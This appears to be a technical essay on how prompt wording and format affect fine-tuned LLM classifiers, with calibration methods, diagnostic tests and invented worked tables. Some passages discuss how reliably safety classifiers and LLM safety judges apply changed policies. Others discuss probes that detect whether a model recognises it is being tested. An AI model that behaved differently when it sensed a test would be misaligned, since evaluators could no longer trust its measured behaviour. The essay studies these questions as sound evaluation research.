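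Sticking seems to require test items that closely resemble the training items. Martin and Roger didn't see it when both the question and the kind of text changed. A model can therefore follow instructions in general but fail to follow a new one about texts like those it was trained to classify, and general benchmarks may miss this failure. After fine-tuning on 42,000 cyber-harm examples, Qwen3-8B scored 0.856 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, compared with 0.854 before. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, didn't change measurably either.

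Further training on general instructions and responses largely corrected both failures and only slightly lowered performance on the original task. A classification example contributes a single token to the training loss, while a general response averaged about 4,000. In one mixture, which had 3,000 classification tokens and about 800 million others, shuffling the two kinds of data together removed most of the benefit of the classification examples. Doing all the classification training first preserved that benefit.

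### When only one rule changes

When a user edits a safety classifier's list of forbidden content, the task may change much less than it does in a switch from hacking to nationality. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took unsafe texts and deleted from the prompt only the rule that each text broke, which changes the correct label from "unsafe" to "safe". Untuned Qwen3-4B changed its label to "safe" on 64% of the texts, and on 82% when it could reason before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a classifier fine-tuned to apply rules written by users, did so on only 36%.

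Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning eroded the ability to reason about rules. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the models differ in size and the study doesn't include a result for DynaGuard's own baseline. Untuned Qwen3-4B also had an F1 score of only 26.9% with the full list, so it may have missed many violations from the start, and a model that often outputs "safe" can do well on this test. The comparison with the reasoning version is more convincing, because that version's F1 with the full list was 55.1%, close to DynaGuard's 56.6%.

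*DynaGuard* (2025) reports much better results. It says that training raised the F1 of Qwen3 models by 28.4 and 22.5 points in two comparisons with the untuned versions, and that the classifier could handle rules it had never seen. Both sets of results could be right. If every unsafe text in an ordinary test breaks a rule on the list, a classifier can score well by recognising generally bad behaviour without checking whether the list forbids it, but this no longer works when the rule is deleted.

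General models used as safety judges have a similar problem. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges, three of them fine-tuned for safety. They define steerability as the share of verdicts that change when the safety policy changes:

(1/*N*) Σ **1**[*f*(*xᵢ* | *s*′) ≠ *f*(*xᵢ* | *s*)],

where *f* is the judge's verdict, *s* and *s*′ are the two policies, and the indicator **1** counts 1 for each changed verdict and 0 otherwise. A higher share isn't automatically better. If the new policy changes the correct label for 10% of the items, a perfect judge changes 10% of its verdicts, so they also measure accuracy against the new policy.

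The judges mostly kept to the idea of safety they had learned in training, even when the prompt told them to use another. They could use new text in the prompt, though. On 194 messages with recent slang or references, adding an explanation of the unfamiliar terms raised the average F1 by 0.06. The judges seem to use new facts in the prompt more readily than new rules.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, got a more favourable result for changed rules. They had four general models judge records of AI agents' actions under a strict policy and then under a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, almost always in the right direction. This result may differ from that of Alloula and colleagues because a lenient policy only moves the threshold for a violation, while some of the policies that Alloula and colleagues describe declare a whole category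 of content acceptable, which conflicts more directly with safety training.

Weng and colleagues also reworded the policies without changing their meaning. This changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, not counting the share that changed when they reran the same prompt. They point out that a judge that ignored the policy would easily pass this test but fail the earlier one. Stability under rewording and the ability to follow a new instruction are therefore separate properties. Martin and Roger's classifiers are stable under rewording but only partly able to follow new instructions. The judges of Weng and colleagues mostly follow new instructions, though rewording changes some of their verdicts. DynaGuard-8B did poorly on both in the tests by Li and colleagues, where changing only the order of the rules lowered its accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

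Not every classifier needs both properties. A company that will only ever ask whether reviews are positive may not mind a classifier that keeps doing that task when the prompt changes, since a garbled prompt would then cause fewer errors.

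## What can a large drop in accuracy mean?

A large drop in accuracy may mean that a classifier has become worse at telling the classes apart. It may also mean that the scoring program can't read many of the answers, or that the classifier now says "yes" too often. The film-review classifier in the earlier example fell from 92% to 62% when the tester reworded the prompt. The table gives three invented sets of results for the same 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, that all produce this 62%:

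| | Unreadable answers | Shifted threshold | Weaker discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 650 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct answers | 620 | 620 | 620 |
| Valid-answer rate | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Yes-rate (share of "yes" among valid answers) | 50% | 88% | 50% |
| Correct on positive reviews, valid answers only | 95% | 100% | 62% |
| Correct on negative reviews, valid answers only | 95% | 24% | 62% |
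| AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The tester can calculate everything except the AUC from the saved answers alone. The AUC also requires the probabilities that the model gave to the label words, which are used to calculate the log-odds of "yes" for each review. The AUC is the share of the 250,000 positive-negative pairs that the log-odds put in the right order.

The AUC values in the table assume that the scores in the two classes follow bell curves of the same width. An accuracy of 92% with evenly balanced errors then corresponds to an AUC of 0.98. In the shifted-threshold case, every score has risen by 2.1 standard deviations. The reviews keep the same order, but 380 negative reviews now score high enough to get a "yes". With weaker discrimination, the two curves have moved closer together, so no threshold would restore the 92% accuracy. The first column assumes that the model still ranks the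 reviews as well as before, even though it often fails to write a readable answer.

A tester who saved only the labels can still set limits on the AUC. These limits can prove that the classifier has lost some ability to discriminate, but not that the ability is intact. In the case of weaker discrimination, 190 positive reviews got a "no" and 190 negative ones got a "yes". Each of those positive reviews must have scored below each of those negative ones, which puts at least 36,100 pairs in the wrong order, so the AUC can't be above 0.86. In the case of the shifted threshold, no positive review got a "no", so the AUC could be anything from 0.24 to 1.

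All of this applies only if the new prompt keeps the information that the label depends on and leaves the correct labels unchanged.

### Answers that the program can't read

An answer can't be correct unless it is valid, so

accuracy = valid-answer rate × accuracy among valid answers.

In the first column, this is 0.65 × 0.954 = 0.62. Accuracy also can't exceed the valid-answer rate, so a classifier with 65% valid answers can't score above 65%, even if all of those answers are correct.

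The same formula can split a drop in two. If *v* is the valid-answer rate and *a* the accuracy among valid answers, with 1 for the training prompt and 2 for the new one, then

drop = (*v*₁ − *v*₂)(*a*₁ + *a*₂)/2 + (*a*₁ − *a*₂)(*v*₁ + *v*₂)/2.

Here, unreadable answers account for 32.8 points of the drop, and the higher accuracy among valid answers offsets 2.8 of them.

That higher accuracy may be misleading, because the reviews with readable answers may be the easier ones. Suppose that with the training prompt the classifier got 637 of those 650 reviews right and 283 of the other 350. Its accuracy on the 650 then fell from 98% to 95%, even though 95% looks like an improvement over its 92% on all 1,000 reviews. The tester can check for this by computing the classifier's accuracy on the same 650 reviews with the training prompt, and can use forced choice to get a label for each of the other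 350. Without forced choice, we know only that the classifier would have scored between 62% and 97% if every answer had been readable.

Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), who work at PayPal, report an extreme case in *Augur*. Their models read about a planned change to a product or policy and recommend one of five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment (apply different rules to different groups) or mitigate (go ahead with safeguards). A version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned with LoRA got 8 of 11 cases right (73%) with the prompt from their application. The same weights got none right with a generic prompt.

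With the generic prompt, the models wrote actions that weren't on the list, such as "rollback" and "delay_release". The scoring program accepted only exact matches, so "delay_release" would count as wrong even if the correct answer was "delay". Khedar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had tied the model's answer format to the application's prompt. An untuned Qwen3-32B also did much worse with the generic prompt, but the fine-tuned version lost more, falling from the best of three models to the worst.

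The drop is probably real, because all eight answers that changed between right and wrong changed for the worse, and eight fair coins would all land the same way only 0.8% of the time. Its size is much less certain because there were only eleven cases. The true accuracy could be anywhere from 39 to 94% with the application's prompt, and as high as 28% with the generic one. The training data were also synthetic records in which a model invented people whom a change might affect, rather than decisions labelled with the correct action, so the result is weaker evidence about classifiers trained on labelled examples.

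Another of their models shows why both factors in the formula matter. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B got 23 of 50 cases right, and every answer was readable. After fine-tuning, it got 3 right, or 6%, and 35 answers were unreadable. Khedar and colleagues call this a failure of compliance and not of judgement. But only 3 of the 15 readable answers were correct, which is 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five actions. At that rate, the model would have scored far below its original 46% even if all 50 answers had been readable. With so few readable answers, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 48%, so it's unclear whether the model's judgement got worse.

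Adding definitions of the five actions to the prompt raised the fine-tuned model's score to 24% and reduced the number of unreadable answers to 17. Accuracy among valid answers rose from 20% to 36%. By the formula above, about 10 of the 18 points gained came from an increase in the number of readable answers, and 8 came from higher accuracy among them.

Sometimes the testing software makes an answer unreadable. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) first reported in *Confidently Wrong* that GPT-5.3 solved 3 of 11 insurance problems. They later found that their software had cut off some responses before the visible answer and counted the empty ones as errors. After they corrected this, the model solved 7. A new prompt could cause the same problem by making a classifier write an explanation before its label, so it's worth checking whether the unreadable outputs end at the length limit.

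Forced choice always produces a label, which can hide that the model was about to write something else. Suppose that after a new prompt the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.0003 and "no" 0.0002, and most of the rest goes to words that would begin a sentence about the film. Forced choice records a valid "yes", but only because of a tiny difference between two words the model would almost never write. In forced choice, the total probability of the label words, here 0.0005, serves the same purpose as a valid-answer rate.

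*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* found that accuracy in untuned Llama models tended to be higher when the label words received higher scores, with a correlation of up to 0.757. Instructions help raise those scores. But leaving out instructions made only a marginal difference to the accuracy of small classifiers trained to read the correct label from the models' internal vectors, and the problems appeared mainly in the final layers. So the models may often have represented the right class internally but failed to turn it into an answer.

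### Too many answers of one kind

Simpson and colleagues also report a case in which nearly every answer was "yes". They asked GPT-5.4 whether contract clauses contain a covenant not to sue, a promise not to bring certain legal claims. The task comes from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tests. They used LegalBench's own prompt, which includes a handful of worked examples, and another with only the rule, the clause and an instruction to answer yes or no.

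| | Prompt with examples | Simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83 of 154 (53.9%) | 143 of 154 (92.9%) |
| "Yes" answers | 152 (98.7%) | 70 (45.5%) |
| Correct when the clause has a covenant | 81 of 81 | 70 of 81 |
| Correct when it doesn't | 2 of 73 | 73 of 73 |

The last two rows aren't in the paper, but they are the only numbers that fit the published totals if every answer was "yes" or "no". With the examples, the model accepted almost everything. Without them, it had no false positives but missed 11 covenants, so it was slightly too strict. Two Claude models scored 96% and 97% using the prompt with examples, so that prompt wasn't bad for every model.

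These results look like the shifted threshold in the invented example, but the paper gives no AUC, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.4 still ranked the clauses correctly when it was answering "yes" to nearly all of them. The success of the simpler prompt shows only that the model can do the task. Simpson and colleagues saw the same bias towards "yes" on four other classification tasks, where GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67%, but they tried the simpler prompt on only one task.

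GPT-5.4 had no task-specific fine-tuning here, so this is evidence about how prompts can shift answers, not about how fine-tuned classifiers respond. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which develops a rule engine that the paper compares with GPT-5.4. But this finding makes the engine's lead look smaller, since the engine scored 97.4% on the same clauses.

With more than two classes, the counterpart of the yes-rate is the share of answers that each label gets. In the Augur test of 50 cases, ten for each action, Claude Sonnet 5 answered "mitigate" 36 times. After Khedar and colleagues added the definitions of the actions to the prompt, it gave that answer 16 times, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 80%. The change probably involved more than a shifted threshold, because the definitions also gave the model information about what each action meant.

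### Moving the threshold back

If the scores have only shifted, moving the threshold should restore the accuracy. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) shows this for GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt. With the same four film reviews as examples, accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on their order. The model was biased towards labels that were frequent in the prompt or near its end, and towards words that were common in its original training data. With one prompt, it gave too many reviews a high probability of being positive, and raising the threshold for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 gave an accuracy of 94%.

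Finding that threshold took labelled reviews. To estimate the bias without labels, Zhao and colleagues put "N/A" in place of the review. An unbiased model should find "N/A" equally likely to be positive and negative, but with another of their prompts GPT-3 made it 61.8% positive. Contextual calibration divides each label's probability by the probability it gets for the empty content:

*q*(label) = *p*(label | review) / *p*(label | "N/A").

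For a review to which the model assigns a 55% probability of being positive, this gives 0.55/0.618 ≈ 0.89 for "Positive" and 0.45/0.382 ≈ 1.18 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative". With two labels, the correction is equivalent to raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. In their experiments, the researchers averaged the results for "N/A", an empty string and a marker for a masked word.

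A text without content doesn't always give a correct estimate of a model's bias. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. If the question and the sentence are both "N/A", they match, which may lead the model to answer "yes". Correcting for this would then push its answers on real items towards "no".

Their alternative, batch calibration, estimates the bias from a batch of *M* real items without using their labels. If *s*(label, *x*) is the log-probability that the model gives to a label for item *x*, the corrected score is

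*s*(label, *x*) − (1/*M*) Σ *s*(label, *xᵢ*),

where the sum runs over the items in the batch. A label that gets high scores across the whole batch loses that general advantage. Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, with one worked example per class. QNLI is the question-and-sentence task, and the figures are accuracies in percent:

| | Uncalibrated | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
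|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, QNLI | 81.2 | 56.9 | 82.5 |
| Smaller model, average of 13 tasks | 66.2 | 62.4 | 74.4 |
| Larger model, QNLI | 64.7 | 69.7 | 87.9 |
| Larger model, average of 13 tasks | 75.2 | 77.8 | 81.1 |

Batch calibration worked well with only about ten unlabelled items. On one inference task, it consistently improved results across ten prompt templates, though some templates still did better than others. It didn't help everywhere; for example, the larger model's accuracy at recognising duplicate questions fell from 82.6% to 79.6%.

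Batch calibration can wrongly adjust an unbiased model when the set of items is unbalanced. Suppose 90% of reviews are positive, and an unbiased model gives positive reviews an average log-odds of 2 and negative ones −2. The average for the batch is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. Subtracting this changes the answer to "negative" for every review whose log-odds lie between 0 and 1.6, and nearly all of those reviews are positive.

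In the invented example, where the reviews are balanced, batch calibration would bring accuracy back to 92% if the threshold had shifted. If discrimination had weakened instead, accuracy would stay at 62%, because there would be no general bias toward "yes" to remove. Recovery after calibration is therefore good evidence of a shifted threshold.

If accuracy doesn't recover after calibration, that is weaker evidence, because the method may have estimated the shift badly. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B answered multiple-choice questions with ten minimal prompts. Calibration with an empty item raised its average accuracy only from 51.2 to 52.0% and lowered the standard deviation across prompts only from 20.7 to 19.9 points. Adding two worked examples per class instead raised the average to 66.7% and cut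 the standard deviation to 2.4 points. On film reviews, calibration slightly lowered accuracy. A tester with labelled validation items can avoid relying on an estimate of the shift by choosing the threshold that works best on those items.

### Splitting a mixed drop

Real drops can easily have several causes at once. A tester who has saved the probabilities can separate them by scoring the same outputs in stages. Suppose the classifier gets these results, again invented:

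| Condition and scoring | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompt | 92% | |
| New prompt, best threshold from validation items | 85% | −7 |
| New prompt, ordinary forced choice | 70% | −15 |
| New prompt, free generation | 62% | −8 |

About 7 points of the drop come from weaker discrimination, 15 from the shifted threshold and 8 from unreadable answers. The last figure is approximate because the two scoring methods can disagree even about readable answers, as they did in Choi's product-search test. Repeating the same stages with the baseline shows how much of each part is specific to the fine-tuned classifier.

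An AUC well below 0.5 indicates that the classifier ranks the classes in reverse. Suppose the training prompt used 1 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones, and the new prompt reverses these labels. A classifier that keeps using the old labels would have an accuracy of 8% and an AUC of 0.02. It still separates the reviews almost perfectly, and swapping its answers would restore its accuracy to 92%.

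### Is prompt sensitivity mostly a scoring problem?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies comes from how those studies scored the answers. They tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the conventional method, forced choice, with letting the model write its answer and asking another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whether it matched the correct one.

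On a set of science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under the conventional method ranged from 25%, the level expected from guessing, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across prompts. Under the judging model, its accuracy averaged 90% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The rankings of four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between rankings under different prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

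Some of the templates help explain this. One asks the model to reply "I have chosen option", followed by its choice. A model that follows this instruction will begin with "I", so comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the start of its reply could be a poor way to measure which option it would pick.

However, the comparison changes both the scoring method and the output being scored, because the conventional method uses probabilities while the judge uses written text. A simple program that searched the written text for the chosen option might have done nearly as well as the judge. Hua and colleagues' results on mathematics problems provide some evidence for this. There, the conventional method was a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and rankings were about as stable as with the judge (correlations of 0.96 for both). A classifier's "yes" or "no" is much easier to parse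 than a mathematical answer, so a judging model is probably unnecessary for classifiers.

Hua and colleagues' own data also show more sensitivity than the small standard deviations suggest. Three students checked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 prompts. Correctness changed with the prompt for 27% of the questions overall, and for 48% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Hua and colleagues take the other 73%, which were either always right or always wrong, as support for their conclusion. But gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out in the accuracy. On the science questions where Gemma-2's accuracy barely moved, correctness still changed with the prompt for 14% of the checked questions. This matters to someone whose message a safety classifier blocks under one prompt wording and allows under another.

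Better scoring wouldn't remove the difference in GPT-5.4's results on the contract clauses either. A judging model would read the 71 false "yes" answers correctly and still mark them wrong. Better scoring also wouldn't explain Claude Sonnet 5's rise from 46% to 80%, since all its answers were readable under both prompts. But those prompts differed in their worked examples or definitions, whereas Hua and colleagues kept the task's content the same, so their claim about wording and layout could still be largely correct for the models they tested.

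None of those models was fine-tuned for a single classification task with a single prompt, so the study doesn't show how much of a fine-tuned classifier's drop comes from scoring. Whether a format failure is an artefact also depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher who wants to know whether a model recognises disasters in tweets is right to accept any clear answer. But if an emergency service's software reads the label from a JSON field, a tweet gets no label when the software can't read the answer, so the strict score is the one that measures how well the service labels tweets.

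## Which further tests separate robustness from sensitivity to format?

A tester who has ruled out unreadable answers and a shifted threshold still doesn't know which part of the prompt the classifier depends on, or whether it retains what it learned about the task. Finding out requires new prompts, new test items or further training. A classifier is format-bound if what it learned in fine-tuning works only when the prompt shares some feature of the training prompt, such as its wording, layout or label words.

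### Unseen prompts, near and far

The cheapest test uses a set of prompts that the classifier never saw in training, grouped by how far they are from the training prompt. For the film-review classifier, trained with "Is the following review positive? Answer yes or no.", the groups might be:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Layout | The same words with an extra line break |
| Wording | "Did the reviewer like the film? Answer yes or no." |
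| Order | The review first, then the question |
| Answer format | "Reply 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one." |
| Surrounding text | Other chat markers, or an added system message |

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses a similar set of prompt variants for multiple-choice questions, including a plain question, one with the instruction moved to the front, one with three worked examples, and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

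A robust classifier should keep about the same gain over the baseline in every group, while a format-bound classifier's gain should shrink with distance, or collapse in the group that changes the feature it depends on. Each group therefore needs separate results. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats prompts as interchangeable only if they share the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. Averaging over all five groups would break that rule.

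In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) ran such a test on models fine-tuned on many tasks. They compared 319 new instructions, collected from graduate students, with instructions from the models' training data. In their main table, the new instructions lowered average accuracy by 2.2 to 5.6 points, depending on the model. Accuracy fell much more on some classification tasks: Alpaca-7B dropped from 32.1% to 16.4% on tasks with several classes, and T0++ lost 11.4 points on yes-or-no tasks. Unreadable answers can't explain these drops, because the scoring was forced choice.

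One study measured how far a model's internal vector under a new instruction was from its vector under the nearest training instruction. Across four groups of tasks, a larger average distance always went with a larger drop in performance. Across individual instructions the relation was weak (p = 0.08), so distance is at best a rough guide to which prompts will fail.

One of their results suggests that an instruction's familiarity can matter more than its meaning. On average across seven datasets, Flan-T5-XXL did better with an instruction from its training that described the wrong task than with a new instruction that described the right one. However, the wrong instruction came from a task with the same form of answer, so it may have helped by indicating how to reply.

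Tests on unseen prompts can overstate or understate a model's robustness. A prompt that differs greatly from the training prompts may lower any model's performance because it leaves out the task or the possible labels, as the minimal prompts in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* do. Comparing the model's scores with the baseline's helps to detect this.

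Paraphrases by a language model may be too easy a test. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions without changing the right answers. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6 points under the worst kind of padding (extra quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt) and none under the worst kind of paraphrase by GPT-4o. Romanou and colleagues point out that a model's paraphrase may standardise the language and so make a question easier, so it's worth having people write at least some of the test prompts.

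### Crossing format with content

A classifier's output should change when the content changes and stay put when only the format does. A crossed design measures both on the same reviews. The tester takes positive reviews, edits a few words in each to reverse the opinion, and puts both versions into both the training format and a new one. The table shows the average log-odds of "yes" for three invented classifiers:

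| | Training format, original | Training format, reversed | New format, original | New format, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 3.0 | −3.0 | 2.8 | −2.9 |
| Shifted | 3.0 | −3.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Format-bound | 3.0 | −3.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

In the training format, reversing the opinion moves every classifier's log-odds by 6 points. In the new format, it moves them by 5.7, 6.0 and 0.4. The second classifier, the shifted one, responds to content as strongly as before, although the new format has raised all its scores by 2. The third, the format-bound one, hardly responds to content any more. If the baseline responds to content in the new format, the format itself isn't the cause of that loss.

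The weak point is the rewriting, which can change more than the tester intends. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built a crossed dataset to study whether a language model distinguishes test questions from ordinary requests:

| | Test question | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|
| Structured format | Questions from standard benchmarks | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
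| Free-form | Opening turns from a dialogue dataset | User requests as written |

Another language model rewrote the prompts, and it sometimes filled in answers that should have stayed blank. The user requests were also much shorter than the benchmark questions, with a median of 113 characters against 248, so Devbunova selected a sample with matching lengths. Some requests don't fit a benchmark format, and leaving them out makes the rewritten group a non-random sample of requests. The free-form test questions are also an imperfect stand-in, because an opening line of dialogue isn't obviously a test.

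### Breaking a link between format and label

A harsher test deliberately builds a shortcut into the training data. Suppose every positive training review appears under the heading "Review:" and every negative one under "Text:". A model can then learn to classify reviews by their content or by their heading, and both rules fit the training data perfectly. The tester swaps the headings at test time. A model that uses the content keeps its accuracy, while one that uses the heading falls towards 0%, rather than the 50% expected from guessing, because every heading now indicates the wrong label.

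Devbunova ran a version of this test with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal vectors of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose own weights stayed fixed. In one training set, all the tests were structured and all the ordinary requests were free-form. The other set included all four groups, so the format no longer gave away the label. The table shows the percentage of each group that the probe called a test:

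| Training data | Structured tests | Free-form tests | Free-form requests | Structured requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format predicts the label | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Format varies independently | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

With the first training set, the probe is almost always right while format and label are linked, and almost always wrong once that link is broken. Layout seems to be responsible, because the probe almost never labeled requests as tests when they were rewritten in an academic tone but without the benchmark structure. Answers filled in by the rewriting model had partly hidden the problem. Before Devbunova removed them, the probe labeled as tests only 55 to 70% of the requests rewritten as multiple-choice questions.

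*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the second row as the recovery of a genuine signal about context. That may be right, but that row's test items came from the same four collections as the training items, so the probe could have learned to recognise the collections instead of the difference between tests and requests. Test items from a fifth collection would help settle this.

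The broken-link test measures how readily a fine-tuned classifier picks up a format cue that predicts the label, but not whether a classifier trained without such a cue needs its prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning with one prompt provides no such cue, because the prompt is the same for every class. The test matters most when developers pool data from several sources, for instance if all the unsafe messages came from one collection with its own layout.

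### Exchanging the label words

A tester can replace the label words with new ones ("good" and "bad" for "yes" and "no") or swap the existing ones, so that "no" means a positive review. *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (2023) does both on nine two-class datasets. Its label words range from natural ("positive" for a positive review) through neutral to unnatural ("negative" for a positive review).

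*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) separates inferring the answer from putting it into label words, though it studies models that learn from examples in the prompt rather than from fine-tuning. When the label words change, a robust classifier makes the same inference and expresses it in the new words. A format-bound classifier may keep writing the old words, or use the new ones with their old meanings. In the latter case, a very low AUC would show that its judgement of the reviews is intact.

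Some replacements for the label words test robustness more strictly than others. Martin and Roger's classifiers performed as well with "yes" and "no" as with the 1 and 0 used in training, but the original model had probably already learned that 1 can mean yes. "Cat" and "dog" would be a much stricter test. The baseline should be tested with the same replacements, because some label words are harder for models in general. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) found that answers in natural language worked better on average than abbreviated symbols. Replacing the label words hardly tests classifiers that never write them, such as those of Raja and Vats.

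A failure right after the label words are exchanged may not be permanent. *Harnessing the Intrinsic Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024) includes a setting in which training starts with the label words shuffled among the classes, and notes that fine-tuning can help the model recover from the mismatch.

### Retraining on a few examples

If a classifier fails in a new format, a little training in that format can show whether it has lost the ability or only the connection between the ability and the prompt. The tester fine-tunes it on a handful of labelled examples in the new format and measures accuracy on separate test items. The baseline gets exactly the same examples. Suppose that the film-review classifier, which scored 62% with the reworded prompt, gives these results:

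| Training examples in the new format | Fine-tuned classifier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 71% |
| 16 | 88% | 74% |
| 64 | 91% | 80% |
| 500 | 92% | 91% |

Sixteen examples restore the fine-tuned classifier almost to its original performance but barely improve the baseline. The classifier therefore can't have learned the whole task from those examples, and must have kept most of what it learned in the original fine-tuning. If it had improved no faster than the baseline, there would be no evidence that it had kept anything.

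The last row shows why the test has to be brief. By 500 examples, the baseline has learned the task from those examples. That number is realistic, since LoRA training on 500 labels closed almost all of the gap to the papers' own methods in Šuppa and Kopčan's experiments. A tester who retrained only the fine-tuned classifier on that many examples would see a large recovery but could conclude very little from it.

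A stricter version of the test uses examples from another task, such as spam detection, with the new layout and the same label words. These examples contain no information about film reviews, so if they restore the classifier's accuracy on reviews but don't help the baseline, that is strong evidence that the classifier had already learned to classify reviews.

Slow recovery is harder to interpret. It could mean that the knowledge is gone, but a bad learning rate or an unlucky choice of sixteen examples could also slow recovery, so the tester should repeat the retraining with several sets of examples. Even if recovery is fast, the classifier that users have still fails in the new format, so it isn't robust.

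### Chess in two formats

Retraining in a new format also raises the question of whether a model would do equally well if its training had used that format from the start. An informal experiment from 2024 suggests that it might not. The experiment used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model now several generations old, to choose the next move in a chess game. Some prompts gave the game so far as one block of standard chess notation, while others gave each move as a separate chat message, alternating between the user and the assistant.

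Before fine-tuning, the rate of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to a little over 25%, even among the prompts that nearly always produced a chess move. Fine-tuning largely removed the differences among the five prompts that used one block of notation, and the five models trained on them often chose the same move. The models trained on separate messages still made more illegal moves and agreed with one another less. Each model was tested on the same format it was trained on, so these differences reflect what the models learned rather than difficulty with a new format.

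The experimenter concluded that a fine-tuned model's performance in one format is not a useful upper bound on what the same model could do in another. Someone who had tried only the separate-message format would have underestimated what fine-tuning could achieve. Without any fine-tuning, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model built to continue text, did better than even the one-block models, making illegal moves only about 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black.

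Readers objected that the claim was too broad. More training examples might have closed the gap. GPT-3.5 had probably seen huge numbers of games in standard notation, so chess may put other formats at an unusual disadvantage. OpenAI didn't disclose its fine-tuning method, and if it used a very light form of LoRA, that might have been too weak to teach an unfamiliar format. Fine-tuning results also depend on settings and chance, so a poor run doesn't prove that a format is bad.

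These are good objections to a general law about fine-tuning, but they weaken the practical point much less, because a developer also has limited data, a particular training method and one model. A single fine-tuning run measures how well that set-up performed in one format, and the developer would have to train in another format to find out whether it works better.

In a later experiment closer to ordinary classification, the same researcher fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 256 tweets labelled positive or negative. The training prompt asked only for an "evaluation", and the labels came in four versions: "Positive" and "Negative", 1 and 0, 0 and 1 (with 0 for positive), and "Horizontal" and "Vertical". Models trained on all four versions fitted the training tweets almost perfectly and carried over to French. When the prompt then asked for the opposite of the evaluation, only models trained with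 "Positive" and "Negative" or with 1 for positive and 0 for negative ever did well. The others ended up giving the same answer every time. Models with near-perfect training accuracy therefore differed considerably in their ability to follow a changed instruction, although there were only three models per version and the "Horizontal" and "Vertical" models were already mediocre on new English tweets.

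### Counting flips

Two prompts can give the same average accuracy even when many individual answers differ. The flip rate is the share of items whose answer changes between the two prompts. Qin and colleagues use its complement, output consistency, which is the share of items whose answer stays the same across templates.

If a two-class classifier has the same accuracy *a* under both prompts, and *a* is at least 50%, its flip rate can be anything from 0 to 2(1 − *a*). A classifier could therefore change its answer on 160 of 1,000 reviews and still score 92% with both prompts, if 80 answers went from right to wrong and 80 from wrong to right.

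A small invented grid shows where such changes come from. It has five reviews and four prompts that ask for the same task, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompt D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Review 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Review 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Review 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Review 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
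| Average | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Prompts A and B are equally accurate but disagree on reviews 3 and 4, a flip rate of 40%. The total variance of the twenty marks is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and it splits into three parts:

- Item: the variance of the five review averages, which is 0.06. Some reviews are harder than others under any prompt.
- Prompt: the variance of the four prompt averages, which is 0.01. Some prompts are slightly better overall.
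- Interaction: the remaining 0.14. Particular prompts suit particular reviews.

For a single cell, the interaction is the mark minus the review's average, minus the prompt's average, plus the overall average. For review 3 under prompt B, that is 0 − 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.7 = −0.6, so the model does much worse there than expected from the two averages. The prompt alone explains 5% of the variance and the interaction explains 67%, so a tester who looked only at the four accuracies would miss most of the instability.

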